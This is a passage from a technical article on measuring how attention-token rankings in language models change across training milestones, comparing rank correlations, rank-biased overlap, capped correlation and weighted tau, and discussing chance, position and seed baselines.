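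| 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.989 | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 1.4% |

Under this model, logits correlated at r = 0.9 give a τ of 0.71, and roughly one pair of tokens in seven changes order. Even a τ this low therefore corresponds to logits that still agree closely.

The conversion also helps interpret some published gaps between coefficients. Jukić and colleagues found higher agreement with Pearson than with Kendall across their datasets and models, and attributed this to reordering among words of similar importance. For two gradient-based methods on movie-review sentences, using the transformer DistilBERT, the average Pearson correlation was 0.54 and the average Kendall τ was 0.31. Under the normal model, a Pearson correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a τ of 0.36. Their scores need not be normal, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the different scales of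 the two coefficients.

The formulas can fail in several ways:

- **Using weights instead of logits.** Softmax makes the weights strongly skewed. In case B, their correlation of 0.96 would predict a τ of 0.81, far from the actual 0.286. The logarithms of the weights, which equal the logits up to a constant, have a correlation of 0.53 and predict 0.36.
- **Attention sinks.** Suppose 999 tokens have logits with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, and a sink sits 20 above their mean at both. The sink raises the overall correlation to 0.64, for which the formula gives τ = 0.44. The actual τ stays near 0.33, because a single sink is in so few pairs.
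- **Shared skew.** *Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (2024) analyzes variables made from two normal components and a shared random factor that can skew both. Even when the components are uncorrelated, τ and ρ differ from zero unless at least one skewness parameter is zero. Putting the components' correlation into the formulas would wrongly give zero.

A checkpoint comparison already has both lists, so computing τ requires no assumption about the logits. The model helps judge whether an observed τ is surprisingly low for a given r, which would suggest that outliers are inflating r or that most of the reordering is among near-ties.

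### When the whole list is the right unit

Full-list coefficients are most informative on short inputs, where the leading tokens appear in a larger share of the pairs. The top three tokens appear in 64% of pairs in a list of eight, 30% in a list of 19 and 0.6% in a list of 1,000. Jain and Wallace report an average length of 19 tokens for the movie-review sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

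*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) used Spearman's ρ to compare token rankings between successive epochs of fine-tuning. It tested small classifiers with inputs set to 128 tokens, ranked tokens by gradient-based scores rather than attention weights, and measured change as 1 − ρ averaged over 500 fixed examples. Short inputs reduce the influence of low-ranked tokens but don't remove it. At the full 128 tokens, only about 5% of token pairs would include any of the top three.

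A full-list coefficient can also make sense for long texts when the research question is about the whole ordering. Suppose a head ranks tokens almost entirely by how recent they are, and fine-tuning makes it rank them by content instead. The change affects thousands of tokens, each with a small weight, and a measure limited to the top few could miss it if the same tokens stayed at the top. A large fall in τ would reveal the change, unless noise among near-ties had already made τ low.

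## Measures that give more weight to the most attended tokens

Search engine rankings have the same long-tail problem. Two engines can return the same first page of results but rank the next million differently. Information retrieval researchers have therefore developed statistics that give more weight to agreement near the top of a ranking, and these also work for attention.

The eight-token example is a useful test because case C, which reversed the top three tokens, looked more stable by τ and ρ than case B, which reversed the bottom five. The table adds four top-weighted statistics.

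| Statistic | Range | Free parameter | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | −1 to 1 | none | 0.286 | 0.786 |
| Spearman's ρ | −1 to 1 | none | 0.524 | 0.905 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0 to 1 | k, here 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0 to 1 | p, here 0.9 | 0.928 | 0.855 |
| Capped rank correlation | a negative minimum to 1 | K, here 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Weighted τ | −1 to 1 | the weights, here 1/rank | 0.628 | 0.615 |

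Rank-biased overlap and capped correlation put the two cases in the opposite order from τ and ρ. Top-3 overlap shows no change in either case, and weighted τ is almost the same for both.

### Top-k overlap and Jaccard similarity

Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that appear among the k most attended at both checkpoints, divided by k. It ignores the order of those tokens. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, objected that this makes two top-10 lists look very close even when one is the reverse of the other. In case C, for example, the first and third tokens trade places and the top-3 overlap stays at 1.

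Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists together. If o is the top-k overlap,

J = o / (2 − o)

Overlap and Jaccard similarity carry the same information, but Jaccard is lower for partial agreement, so thresholds need converting between them. Two top-10 lists that share eight tokens have an overlap of 0.80 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) used Jaccard similarity to compare sets of important attention heads, not tokens, before and after instruction tuning. They decided in advance to count values above 0.6 as high and values below 0.3 as low. These limits correspond to overlaps of 0.75 and 0.46.

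Both measures average above zero for unrelated rankings. Two unrelated rankings of N tokens share a fraction k/N of their top k on average, which is 0.01 for the top 10 of 1,000 tokens but 0.31 for the top 10,000 of 32,768. An overlap of 0.31 is therefore far above chance in the first case but at chance in the second. Correcting an overlap o to (o − k/N)/(1 − k/N) gives a value that is 0 on average for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical top-k sets.

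The sharp cutoff causes trouble of its own. A token that slips from rank 10 to rank 11 lowers the top-10 overlap exactly as much as one that falls from rank 1 to the bottom of the list. If the tokens around the cutoff have nearly equal weights, noise alone can change the result. Computing the overlap at several values of k shows where in the list the disagreement lies:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
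|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Case C | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Case C would appear as a complete change in a study that reported only k = 1, and as no change in one that reported only k = 5. The choice of k also affects comparisons in published data. On one set of prompts, Pandere and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 1.00 for the top 10 heads of Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.67 for those of Gemma-3-4B. For the top 20, the values were 0.82 and 0.90, so which model had the more stable heads depended on k.

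### Rank-biased overlap

Instead of choosing one k, a statistic can average the overlap over many depths. Fagin and colleagues proposed an equal-weight version, which takes the mean disagreement at every depth from 1 to k. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, gives the shallow depths more weight:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

A_d is the top-k overlap at k = d, and p is a number between 0 and 1. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) derives the measure from a simple model of a person reading search results. The reader compares the two lists from the top and, after each rank, continues with probability p. RBO is the average overlap at the depth where the reader stops.

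That average depth is 1/(1 − p), so p = 0.9 corresponds to 10 tokens and p = 0.999 to 1,000. At p = 0.9, the ten highest ranks carry about 86% of the total weight. With this weighting, RBO is almost independent of the length of a long text, but tokens ranked below the first few dozen have almost no effect on the score.

In case C, the overlap is 1 below its maximum at depth 1 and 0.5 below it at depth 2. These depths have weights 0.1 and 0.09, so RBO is 1 − 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.855. In case B, the shortfalls come at depths 4 to 7 and lower RBO by 0.072 in total, to 0.928. Case B scores higher at every p between 0 and 1, but the gap depends heavily on p. At p = 0.5, case B scores 0.966 and case C scores 0.375.

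The sum runs to infinity but the lists stop at depth 8, so the calculation needs a rule for the missing depths. The values above use the extrapolated form, which assumes that the overlap at the last depth continues. Stopping the sum at depth 8 would give two identical rankings a score of only 0.57. The difference is negligible with thousands of tokens and p = 0.9, but for short inputs or a p close to 1, a paper should say which form it used.

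Webber and colleagues designed the measure for lists that are incomplete or share only some members. They compute lower and upper bounds on the score from the top of each list, and the gap between the bounds can only narrow as the comparison goes deeper. A researcher can therefore save the 100 largest attention weights per query instead of all 32,000. At p = 0.9, the depths beyond 100 have a combined weight of less than 0.00003.

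Attention sinks strongly affect RBO. If a sink ranks first at both checkpoints, the overlap is at least 1/d at every depth d. At p = 0.9, this alone gives an RBO of 0.26, even if the rankings share no other tokens near the top.

### Capped rank correlation

Capped rank correlation is a variant of Spearman's correlation that includes the tokens in the tail but ignores their order. Tokui and colleagues introduced a version with K = 10,000 for their long-context models. They rank all visible tokens at each checkpoint, replace every rank beyond K with K + 1, and compute the Pearson correlation of the two lists.

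In case B with K = 3, both lists become 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, so the correlation is 1. In case C, the later list begins 3, 2, 1 instead, and the correlation falls to 0.58.

Fagin and colleagues had used a similar method for search results, where the order below the top k is unknown. One of their distances places every missing item at position k + 1 and adds up the absolute differences in rank. Another counts the pairs of items that the two lists rank in opposite order. If two items appear in one list and neither appears in the other, their order in the second list is unknown, so this distance adds a fixed penalty between 0 and 1. In case C with k = 3, the first distance is 4 out of a possible 12, and the second, with a penalty of 0, is 3 out of a possible 9. Both distances are 0 in case B.

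These distances suit a study that saved only the top of each ranking. If a study saved all the attention weights from both checkpoints, the order of every pair of tokens is known, so no penalty is needed.

### What a value of capped correlation means

The range of capped correlation depends on the length of the text. This dependence and the figures in this part follow from the formula rather than from experiments.

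Give each token K + 1 minus its capped rank as points. The most attended token gets K points, the token at rank K gets 1, and every token beyond K gets 0. Reversing the direction of both lists leaves their correlation unchanged, so capped correlation equals the correlation of these points. Let x_j and y_j be the points of token j before and after the milestone, let N be the number of visible tokens, and let f = K/N. When K is large, the points have a mean of about Kf/2 and their squares add up to about K³/3. The sum of squared deviations from the mean is then

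S = K³/3 − K³f/4 = K³(4 − 3f)/12

and the capped correlation is

ρ_K = (Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ − K³f/4) / S

If the two top-K sets share no tokens, every product xⱼyⱼ is zero and the correlation takes its lowest possible value, −3f/(4 − 3f). If the sets contain the same tokens in random order, the products add up to about K³/4 and the correlation is 3(1 − f)/(4 − 3f). The table gives several such cases for K = 10,000.

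| Top 10,000 tokens before and after | Formula | N = 32,768 | N = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token in common | −3f/(4 − 3f) | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| Random half in common, random order | 3(0.5 − f)/(4 − 3f) | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Same set, reversed order | (2 − 3f)/(4 − 3f) | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Same set, random order | 3(1 − f)/(4 − 3f) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First 5,000 unchanged, the rest replaced | (3.5 − 3f)/(4 − 3f) | 0.84 | 0.86 |

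Values from texts of different lengths are therefore on different scales. Two checkpoints that share half of their top 10,000 tokens would score 0.19 on the shorter text and 0.29 on the longer one. Only the score for identical rankings (1) and the average score for unrelated rankings (0) stay the same at every length. Keeping K/N constant removes the problem, for instance by using K = 10,000 for 32,768 tokens and K = 20,000 for 65,536.

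The score depends more on which tokens the two sets share than on their order. Going from no common tokens to the same set in random order covers exactly three quarters of the range, whatever f is, and putting that set in the right order adds the last quarter. A head can therefore score near 0.7 on a long text when it attends to the same 10,000 tokens but in a completely random order.

Fagin and colleagues argue that two lists with the same items in reverse order should score about halfway between identical lists and lists with nothing in common. Capped correlation meets this recommendation when K is large, scoring reversed lists exactly at the midpoint.

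A large K also makes the measure insensitive to individual tokens. If both lists have no ties at the cutoff, the correlation can be written with the differences dⱼ = xⱼ − yⱼ:

ρ_K = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / (K³(4 − 3f))

When K = N, this measure becomes Spearman's ρ, which barely changes when one token moves in a long list. Suppose a token rises from rank 5,000 to rank 1 in a text of 32,768 tokens, and each of the 4,999 tokens above it drops one place. The squared differences add up to about 25 million. Spearman's formula multiplies this sum by 6 and divides it by about N³, so ρ falls by only about 0.000004. A jump from rank 20,000 to rank 1 lowers ρ by only about 0.00007, even though that token could be the one the model needs to find in a retrieval task.

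Capped correlation removes noise from the far tail, but it still counts every place in the top 10,000 equally, which is also the weakness of the statistics it replaces. Reversing the order of the 100 most attended tokens lowers it by less than 0.000001, while shuffling ranks 5,001 to 10,000 lowers it by 0.04.

### Weighted τ

Weighting the pairs in Kendall's τ keeps the whole ranking in play without giving every pair the same influence. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, assigns each token a weight that falls with its rank and gives each pair the sum of its two token weights. With the weights he recommends, a pair of tokens at ranks r and s counts

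1/r + 1/s

Weighted τ is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the user chooses the function that turns ranks into weights. Vigna adds the weights of the two tokens in a pair rather than multiplying them, because a product would give almost no weight to a swap between the first and last tokens. His formula also handles ties as τ-b does.

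In the eight-token example, the weights of all pairs sum to 19.02. The ten discordant pairs in case B weigh 3.54 in total, and the three in case C weigh 3.67, so the scores are 0.628 and 0.615. Squaring the ranks, which gives token weights of 1/r², changes the scores to 0.88 and 0.49, so whether the two changes look about equally large depends on the choice of weights.

Vigna tested different weights on the link graph of English Wikipedia, which had about four million pages. Ranking pages by the number of incoming links and by PageRank, an importance score that also depends on where the links come from, gave almost the same top 20 pages. Their Kendall τ was only 0.75, because the order of obscure pages was noisy. Two other scores, closeness and harmonic centrality, had the highest τ, 0.92, although the top 20 pages by closeness were nearly isolated.

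With weights of 1/r, the first correlation rose to 0.95 and the second fell to 0.28, which fits the lists of top pages much better. Logarithmically decreasing weights gave 0.76 and 0.91, hardly different from plain τ. Weights of 1/r² put too much emphasis on the top ranks and raised the correlations among the sensible scores to 1.00. The sum of 1/r² stays finite however long the list grows, so the tail has almost no influence.

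Vigna raises the same objection to RBO, whose weights shrink exponentially. He considers such weights reasonable for very short lists or when only the first few items matter. RBO with a moderate p therefore fits a head that puts most of its attention on a handful of tokens, but it would give little weight to most of the tokens a diffuse head attends to.

A token's weight depends on its rank, which can differ between the checkpoints. Vigna computes the statistic twice, with weights based on each checkpoint's ranks in turn, and averages the results. If one token rises from rank 500 to rank 1 in a text of 1,000 tokens, the statistic is 0.998 with weights from the earlier ranks and 0.865 with weights from the later ones, so using only the earlier ranks would barely reflect the change in the most attended token.

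### Three changes in a longer text

Eight tokens are too few to show how these statistics behave on realistic inputs, so the next table uses the earlier text of 1,000 tokens. It covers the two changes already described, in which the top ten tokens reverse order or the other 990 are put in random order, and a new one, in which a single token rises from rank 500 to rank 1. Values for the random order are averages.

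| Statistic | Top ten reversed | Other 990 shuffled | One token rises to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.9998 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| Weighted τ, weights 1/r | 0.993 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Capped correlation, K = 10 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Top-10 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Weighted τ hardly changes when the top ten tokens are reversed. Each leading token has a lot of weight, but that weight is spread over its pairs with all 999 other tokens, and only nine of those pairs change order. A high weighted τ on a long text therefore shows that the leading tokens stayed near the top, but they may have changed order among themselves. RBO and capped correlation with a small K detect the reversal clearly.

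RBO also falls to 0.86 when only the tail is shuffled, because it gives some weight to depths beyond ten. Capped correlation with K = 10 does not change. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much attention the other 990 tokens receive.

### Choosing K

The cumulative attention curve answers that question. For one head and one query, sort the attention weights from largest to smallest and add up the first n:

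C(n) = a₍₁₎ + a₍₂₎ + … + a₍ₙ₎

where a₍₁₎ is the largest weight. In the eight-token example before the milestone, C(1) is 0.40 and C(3) is 0.80, so a cutoff of K = 3 covers four fifths of the attention. Tokui and colleagues sorted and summed each list of weights separately, averaged the curves and used them to choose their cutoff, which they describe as a heuristic.

An average curve can misrepresent individual heads. If the logits in a very long text follow a normal distribution, 90% of a head's attention goes to the top 61% of tokens when the standard deviation is 1, but to about the top 4% when it is 3. A K that fits the first head would include many barely attended tokens in the second, and their order would dominate the score. Plotting the curves for separate layers or groups of heads shows whether one K suits them all.

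The curve also changes when attention sharpens at the milestone, so K should depend on both checkpoints. One simple rule is to take the smallest K at which C(K) reaches a chosen share, such as 90%, at both checkpoints. Both rankings must use the same K. Otherwise a change in sharpness would change which ranks are compared, and the result would again mix sharpening with reordering.

A K large enough to cover 90% of the attention may include thousands of tokens, which hides changes among the first ten. It therefore makes sense to report agreement at several cutoffs, such as K = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with the average share of attention that each covers. If agreement is low at 10 but high at 10,000, the head has mostly reordered its leading tokens within a stable set. The opposite pattern suggests that the top tokens stayed the same while lower-ranked ones changed. Researchers should choose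 the cutoffs before seeing the results, because with enough cutoffs to choose from, they may find one that supports almost any conclusion.

The table matches common questions to the statistics that answer them.

| Question | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Does the same token come first? | Top-1 overlap, averaged over texts and queries |
| Do the same few tokens lead, in any order? | Top-k overlap or Jaccard similarity at several k, next to the chance level |
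| Has the order of the leading tokens changed? | RBO with 1/(1 − p) close to the number of tokens of interest, or capped correlation with a small K |
| Does a head still attend to the same broad part of a long text? | Capped correlation with K from the cumulative curve and K/N constant across lengths |
| Have the leading tokens kept their place relative to the rest of the text? | Weighted τ with weights 1/r |
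| Has the order changed anywhere, including the tail? | Kendall's τ |
| How similar are two rankings if only the top of each was saved? | RBO with its bounds, or the top-k distances of Fagin and colleagues |
| Has attention become more concentrated, or moved between tokens? | Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence |

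## How much disagreement arises without the milestone

A correlation of 0.7 between attention rankings before and after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without a baseline. If rankings from two checkpoints in the last week of pretraining correlate at 0.98, fine-tuning changed the ranking a great deal. If ordinary pretraining over the same number of steps also gives 0.7, fine-tuning may have had no effect beyond that of ordinary training. And if rankings of two unrelated texts correlate at 0.65 because the head prefers recent tokens, the checkpoints share little beyond that preference.

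A comparison needs two reference values. The lower is the agreement that chance and position produce without any shared response to content. The higher is the agreement between models that no milestone separates, and 1 minus this value is the baseline disagreement.

### Chance

The chance level of k/N for top-k overlap is only an average, and single comparisons scatter around it. For two unrelated rankings of N tokens, the number X of tokens that their top k share follows the hypergeometric distribution,

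P(X = x) = C(k, x) · C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the top 10 of 1,000 tokens, the chance of sharing at least one token is 9.6%, at least two 0.4% and at least three 0.008%. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore very unlikely to be an accident.

With long lists, an overlap can be very unlikely to arise by chance and still be barely larger than the chance average. Two unrelated top-10,000 sets from 32,768 tokens share 3,052 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 38. An overlap of 0.32, or 3,200 shared tokens, is almost four standard deviations above that average but only 0.015 higher as a fraction of the list. Two checkpoints from one training run will nearly always overlap more than unrelated rankings would, so an above-chance overlap is weak evidence of stability.

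### Position

Two heads that both favour recent tokens and the first token will rank the tokens of any text similarly, even if they respond to completely different content. If position explains 70% of the variance in a head's logits at both checkpoints, with the same pattern each time, and the rest depends on content in unrelated ways, the logits will still correlate at 0.7.

One remedy is to adjust the correlation for position:

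r_adjusted = (r₁₂ − r₁ₚ r₂ₚ) / √((1 − r₁ₚ²)(1 − r₂ₚ²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two checkpoints, and r₁ₚ and r₂ₚ are the checkpoints' correlations with position. If position has a linear effect in the example, r₁ₚ and r₂ₚ both have size √0.7, so the adjusted correlation is (0.7 − 0.7)/0.3 = 0. Using ranks instead of logits gives an adjusted Spearman correlation.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, made a similar adjustment within single models. They measured how much each next-token prediction in a chain of reasoning changed when they replaced the chain's first token, for example "First" with "Okay". Positions with more sensitive predictions tended to give more attention to that first token, with average Spearman correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. Both quantities can drift along the text, but removing their linear position trends lowered the correlations only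 slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.38. The result concerns attention from many query positions to one token, not the agreement between two checkpoints.

A linear adjustment can miss other position patterns. If a head attends most to both ends of a text and least to the middle, its ranks may not correlate with position, and the adjustment would leave the agreement unchanged. A more flexible method is to run each checkpoint on many texts of equal length, average the logits at each position, and subtract these averages before ranking, which removes any fixed position pattern.

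The other remedy is a mismatched-input baseline. The researcher ranks the tokens of text A at the earlier checkpoint and those of text B at the later one, then correlates the two rankings by position, pairing the 50th token of A with the 50th token of B. Because the content differs, any agreement must come from position or from wording that the texts share. In the example above, this baseline would be 0.7, the same as the correlation for matching texts, showing that the checkpoints agree only on position.

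If matching texts gave 0.85 instead, the correlation between the content parts would be (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.5. This calculation assumes that the effects of position and content are independent and additive, so the report should also include both original correlations. The mismatched texts should have the same length, and both rankings should exclude template markers, because they would match in every pair of texts.

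### Models that skip the milestone

At the high end, the right baseline depends on which explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

| Baseline | What differs between the two models | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby checkpoints | Some training steps on the same side of the milestone | Ordinary drift |
| Further training on unchanged data | The same amount of training as the milestone, on the old data | The effect of extra training without new data |
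| Another random seed | The initial parameters, the order of the data, or both | Dependence on chance events in training |
| Parameter perturbation | Random noise added to the parameters | Sensitivity to small changes in the model |

Nearby checkpoints are the easiest baseline to obtain when the developers have published them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined nine random seeds of the small open model Pythia-14M at 154 checkpoints each, and these checkpoints could supply both drift and seed baselines. The baseline checkpoints should be the same number of training steps apart as the checkpoints before and after the milestone.

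The amount of disagreement also depends on the stage of training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, with an expected onset between steps 512 and 2,000. Rankings from checkpoints on either side of that period could disagree strongly without any scheduled milestone, so they would make a poor baseline for a change late in training.

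Drift also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining and may raise it again for the next stage. The last pretraining checkpoints therefore differ very little, so a change caused only by the higher learning rate could be mistaken for an effect of the new data.

Further training on unchanged data avoids this problem. The researcher starts a second run from the earlier checkpoint with the milestone's number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but uses the old data. Suppose Kendall's τ with the starting point is 0.90 after this control run and 0.70 after the real milestone. These values mean that 5% and 15% of pairs flipped, so the new data raised the share by 10 percentage points. The control takes as much compute as the milestone, which is practical for a short fine-tuning stage but rarely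 for a long one.

Using another seed can mean repeating only the fine-tuning from the same base model, which takes little compute, or repeating the pretraining. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* found that the timing of previous-token attention was similar across seeds but its location varied considerably. A comparison between pretraining seeds must therefore match heads first, as Bali and colleagues did, or combine attention over many heads.

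*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared models by their per-token attention profiles on 850 documents, after removing the effect of position. The comparison is based on tokens, but its scores are not rank correlations for single heads.

| Pair of models | Number of pairs | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.968 |
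| Same family and data, different sizes | 22 | 0.889 |
| Pythia models of the same size, different pretraining seeds | 225 | 0.821 |
| Different labs, data and tokenizers | 85 | 0.755 |

Post-training appears to change the profile less than a new pretraining seed does, but the seed pairs were compared on longer texts, so their agreement is not directly comparable with the others. An agreement score can be misleading on its own. On this scale, 0.7 would be lower than the average between models from different labs (last row).

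Disagreement between pretraining seeds is also a lenient baseline for comparing two checkpoints of one run, because an instruction-tuned model starts from all of its base model's parameters, while independent runs share none. A milestone can change the ranking far more than ordinary drift would and still cause much less disagreement than a change of seed. Agreement above the seed level therefore shows only that the milestone changed the ranking less than retraining from a new seed would have.

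Agreement between seeds may depend on model size. Each of ten Pythia-410m runs agreed at 0.942 with the average of the other nine. Averaging raises agreement because it removes some of the quirks of individual runs. If the score behaves like a correlation and all pairs are equally similar, 0.942 corresponds to about 0.90 between two single runs, above the 0.821 for all Pythia seed pairs. A baseline from a smaller model could therefore overstate how much a larger one varies between seeds.

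### Why older seed studies disagree

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups measured how much attention varies between training runs and reached different conclusions. They mainly studied small classifiers in which a single attention layer assigns weights to the words of a text, often after a recurrent network has processed them in sequence. Their numbers can't serve as a baseline for attention heads in a modern transformer, but the reasons their conclusions differed still apply.

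Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning*, trained a network to judge whether the same person wrote two Amazon reviews. They used 5-fold cross-validation, in which each run trains on a different part of the data. They multiplied each word's attention weight by its sentence's weight, then computed Kendall's τ between one reference run and the others. They presented the results in histograms and described the agreement as high. Some of this agreement may come from sentence position, because the network often gave the last sentence of a review a high weight.

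Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained eight models with different seeds and compared their attention using Jensen-Shannon divergence rather than ranks. Attention was robust to the choice of seed on the short sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). It was much less stable on Diabetes, a set of hospital discharge summaries averaging 1,858 tokens, where attention for patients without the diagnosis was fairly arbitrary.

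Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, were more pessimistic. They trained ten convolutional and ten recurrent models per dataset, compared the top 20% of tokens by Jaccard distance (1 minus Jaccard similarity), and reported that on average 40% to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds. If these figures are Jaccard distances, the top sets still shared 57% to 75% of their tokens, well above the 20% expected by chance. In their results, SST was also near the stable end and Diabetes near the unstable end, so their data agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter's more than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

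Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, proposed a more stable replacement for attention. When they tested ordinary attention with a recurrent network, some SST sentences had large divergences between seeds, which seems to contradict Wiegreffe and Pinter's earlier result. Both papers plotted the largest divergence that each text reached across the seeds. This maximum tends to grow as researchers add seeds, so the plots are comparable only if both papers used the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also used a different network, which reads the text in both directions.

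The studies used different data, networks, text lengths and statistics, and they had no common threshold for "stable". A baseline is useful only if it uses the same statistic, texts and type of model as the milestone comparison.

The Diabetes result also suggests why some rankings vary more than others. A summary for a patient with diabetes may contain a few decisive words, such as the name of a drug. But no particular word shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so many different attention patterns may lead to the same correct answer.

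### Interchangeable tokens

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when input features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, and one model relies more on the first while an equally good model relies more on the second. A fixed ranking must contradict one of the models, and a ranking that follows each model must change between them. The only other choice is to report a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

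For approximately interchangeable features, they give the probability that a retrained model reverses the usual order as

P(flip) = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across training runs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% when Δ is zero, 16% when Δ equals σ and 2% when Δ is twice σ. Related features do not always swap. In data from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of correlated features kept their order because their importance differed clearly.

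Caraker and colleagues also tested attention in DistilBERT. They made ten copies of the model and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the attention parameters. They ranked the tokens in each of ten sentences by the average attention received across all heads and layers. They then fine-tuned the original model on SST with five seeds, for one or three epochs (full passes through the training data).

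| Models compared | Mean Spearman's ρ | Unstable adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten perturbed copies | 0.637 | 88% |
| Five seeds, one epoch | 0.956 | 14.5% |
| Five seeds, three epochs | 0.965 | 14.5% |

The percentages are shares of neighbouring token pairs, not of all token pairs, and they count a pair as unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of the models. The 88% figure therefore does not mean that 88% of pairs flipped in any one model. A single flip among the five fine-tuned models was enough to make a pair unstable, while the ten perturbed copies needed two. Under fine-tuning, the order of "not" and "bad" flipped in 40% of the models, and the order of "particularly" and "sharp" flipped in 60%.

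The gap between 88% and 14.5% mostly reflects how much the parameters changed. Caraker and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning moved them by about 0.001, a twentieth of the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as DistilBERT's default for its initial random parameters, so it was not small for this model. For a milestone study, a fairer perturbation would match the size of each matrix's parameter change across the milestone. The researcher should also check that the perturbed copies still perform well, because swaps in a damaged model are not evidence that tokens are interchangeable.

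Caraker and colleagues call the attention result preliminary and do not claim their theorem covers attention weights. The test also compares fine-tuned models with one another, not with the model before fine-tuning. Even so, it shows that the order of some pairs can depend on the seed even when the average correlation is high. If "not" and "bad" swap ranks between seeds, then a swap between them from before a milestone to after it is weak evidence that the milestone caused the change.

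One practical response is to measure each pair's stability in the baseline runs. For M runs, let m be the average difference between two tokens' scores and s its standard deviation. Caraker and colleagues treat the order as unstable when

|m| / (s/√M) < 1.96

and recommend at least five models. A milestone study could count flips only among pairs that pass this test, and report the remaining pairs as ties.

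### Training runs are the unit of replication

Boenninghoff and colleagues reported p ≤ 0.01 for every correlation they computed. A p-value like this tests whether two rankings are completely unrelated. For unrelated rankings of n tokens without ties, Kendall's τ has a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

The reviews averaged 282 tokens. At that length, the standard deviation of τ under random ordering is 0.04, so any τ above about 0.10 gives p < 0.01, even though 45% of pairs are in opposite orders at τ = 0.10. With 32,000 tokens, a τ of 0.01 is enough. The formula also assumes that every ordering is equally likely, which is false because of position effects alone. The p-value therefore doesn't measure how stable a ranking is or whether a milestone changed it.

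Adding texts does not solve the problem if all the results come from one training run. Suppose a study averages the agreement over T texts and R independent repetitions of the milestone, with the same texts in each. Ignoring interactions between texts and runs, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_run²/R + σ_text²/T)

where σ_run and σ_text are the standard deviations between runs and between texts. If σ_run is 0.05 and σ_text is 0.15, one run with 300 texts has a standard error of 0.051. Using 3,000 texts lowers it only to 0.050, while five runs with the original 300 texts lower it to 0.024.

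Comparing a single pair of checkpoints can support conclusions about those two checkpoints. The independent units in that comparison are texts rather than tokens, heads or query positions, because all rankings from one text share its content. Liu and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole questions and keeping all the reasoning from each question together. Showing that fine-tuning in general reorders attention requires repeated fine-tuning runs, ideally from several base models.

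Pairs of runs are not independent replicates. Ten seeds form 45 pairs, and each run appears in nine of them, so one unusual run affects a fifth of the results. The 225 Pythia pairs are consistent with ten runs at each of five model sizes, or 50 training runs in total.

The best practical design is often to start several runs from the same checkpoint, train some on the new data and some on the old, and compare each result with that checkpoint. Each run gives one average agreement score. With three runs in each group, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, even if the two groups separate completely. Five runs in each group lower that minimum to 0.004.

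## Continued pretraining on long contexts

Developers usually pretrain a language model on short texts first, because attention over long texts takes much more compute. They then continue pretraining on longer texts so that the model can find information across a wider context. Tokui and colleagues compared token rankings before and after this continued pretraining to learn whether changes in the rankings explain why some models become better at retrieval than others.

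### Three head sizes and two kinds of training

The study's main question was whether a model retrieves better with a few wide heads or many narrow ones. The models have 0.6 billion parameters and 24 layers, six of which attend to the whole context. Each of those six layers has 16 query heads of 128 dimensions, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512. The total width is always 2,048, so all three designs have the same number of parameters and need essentially the same compute.

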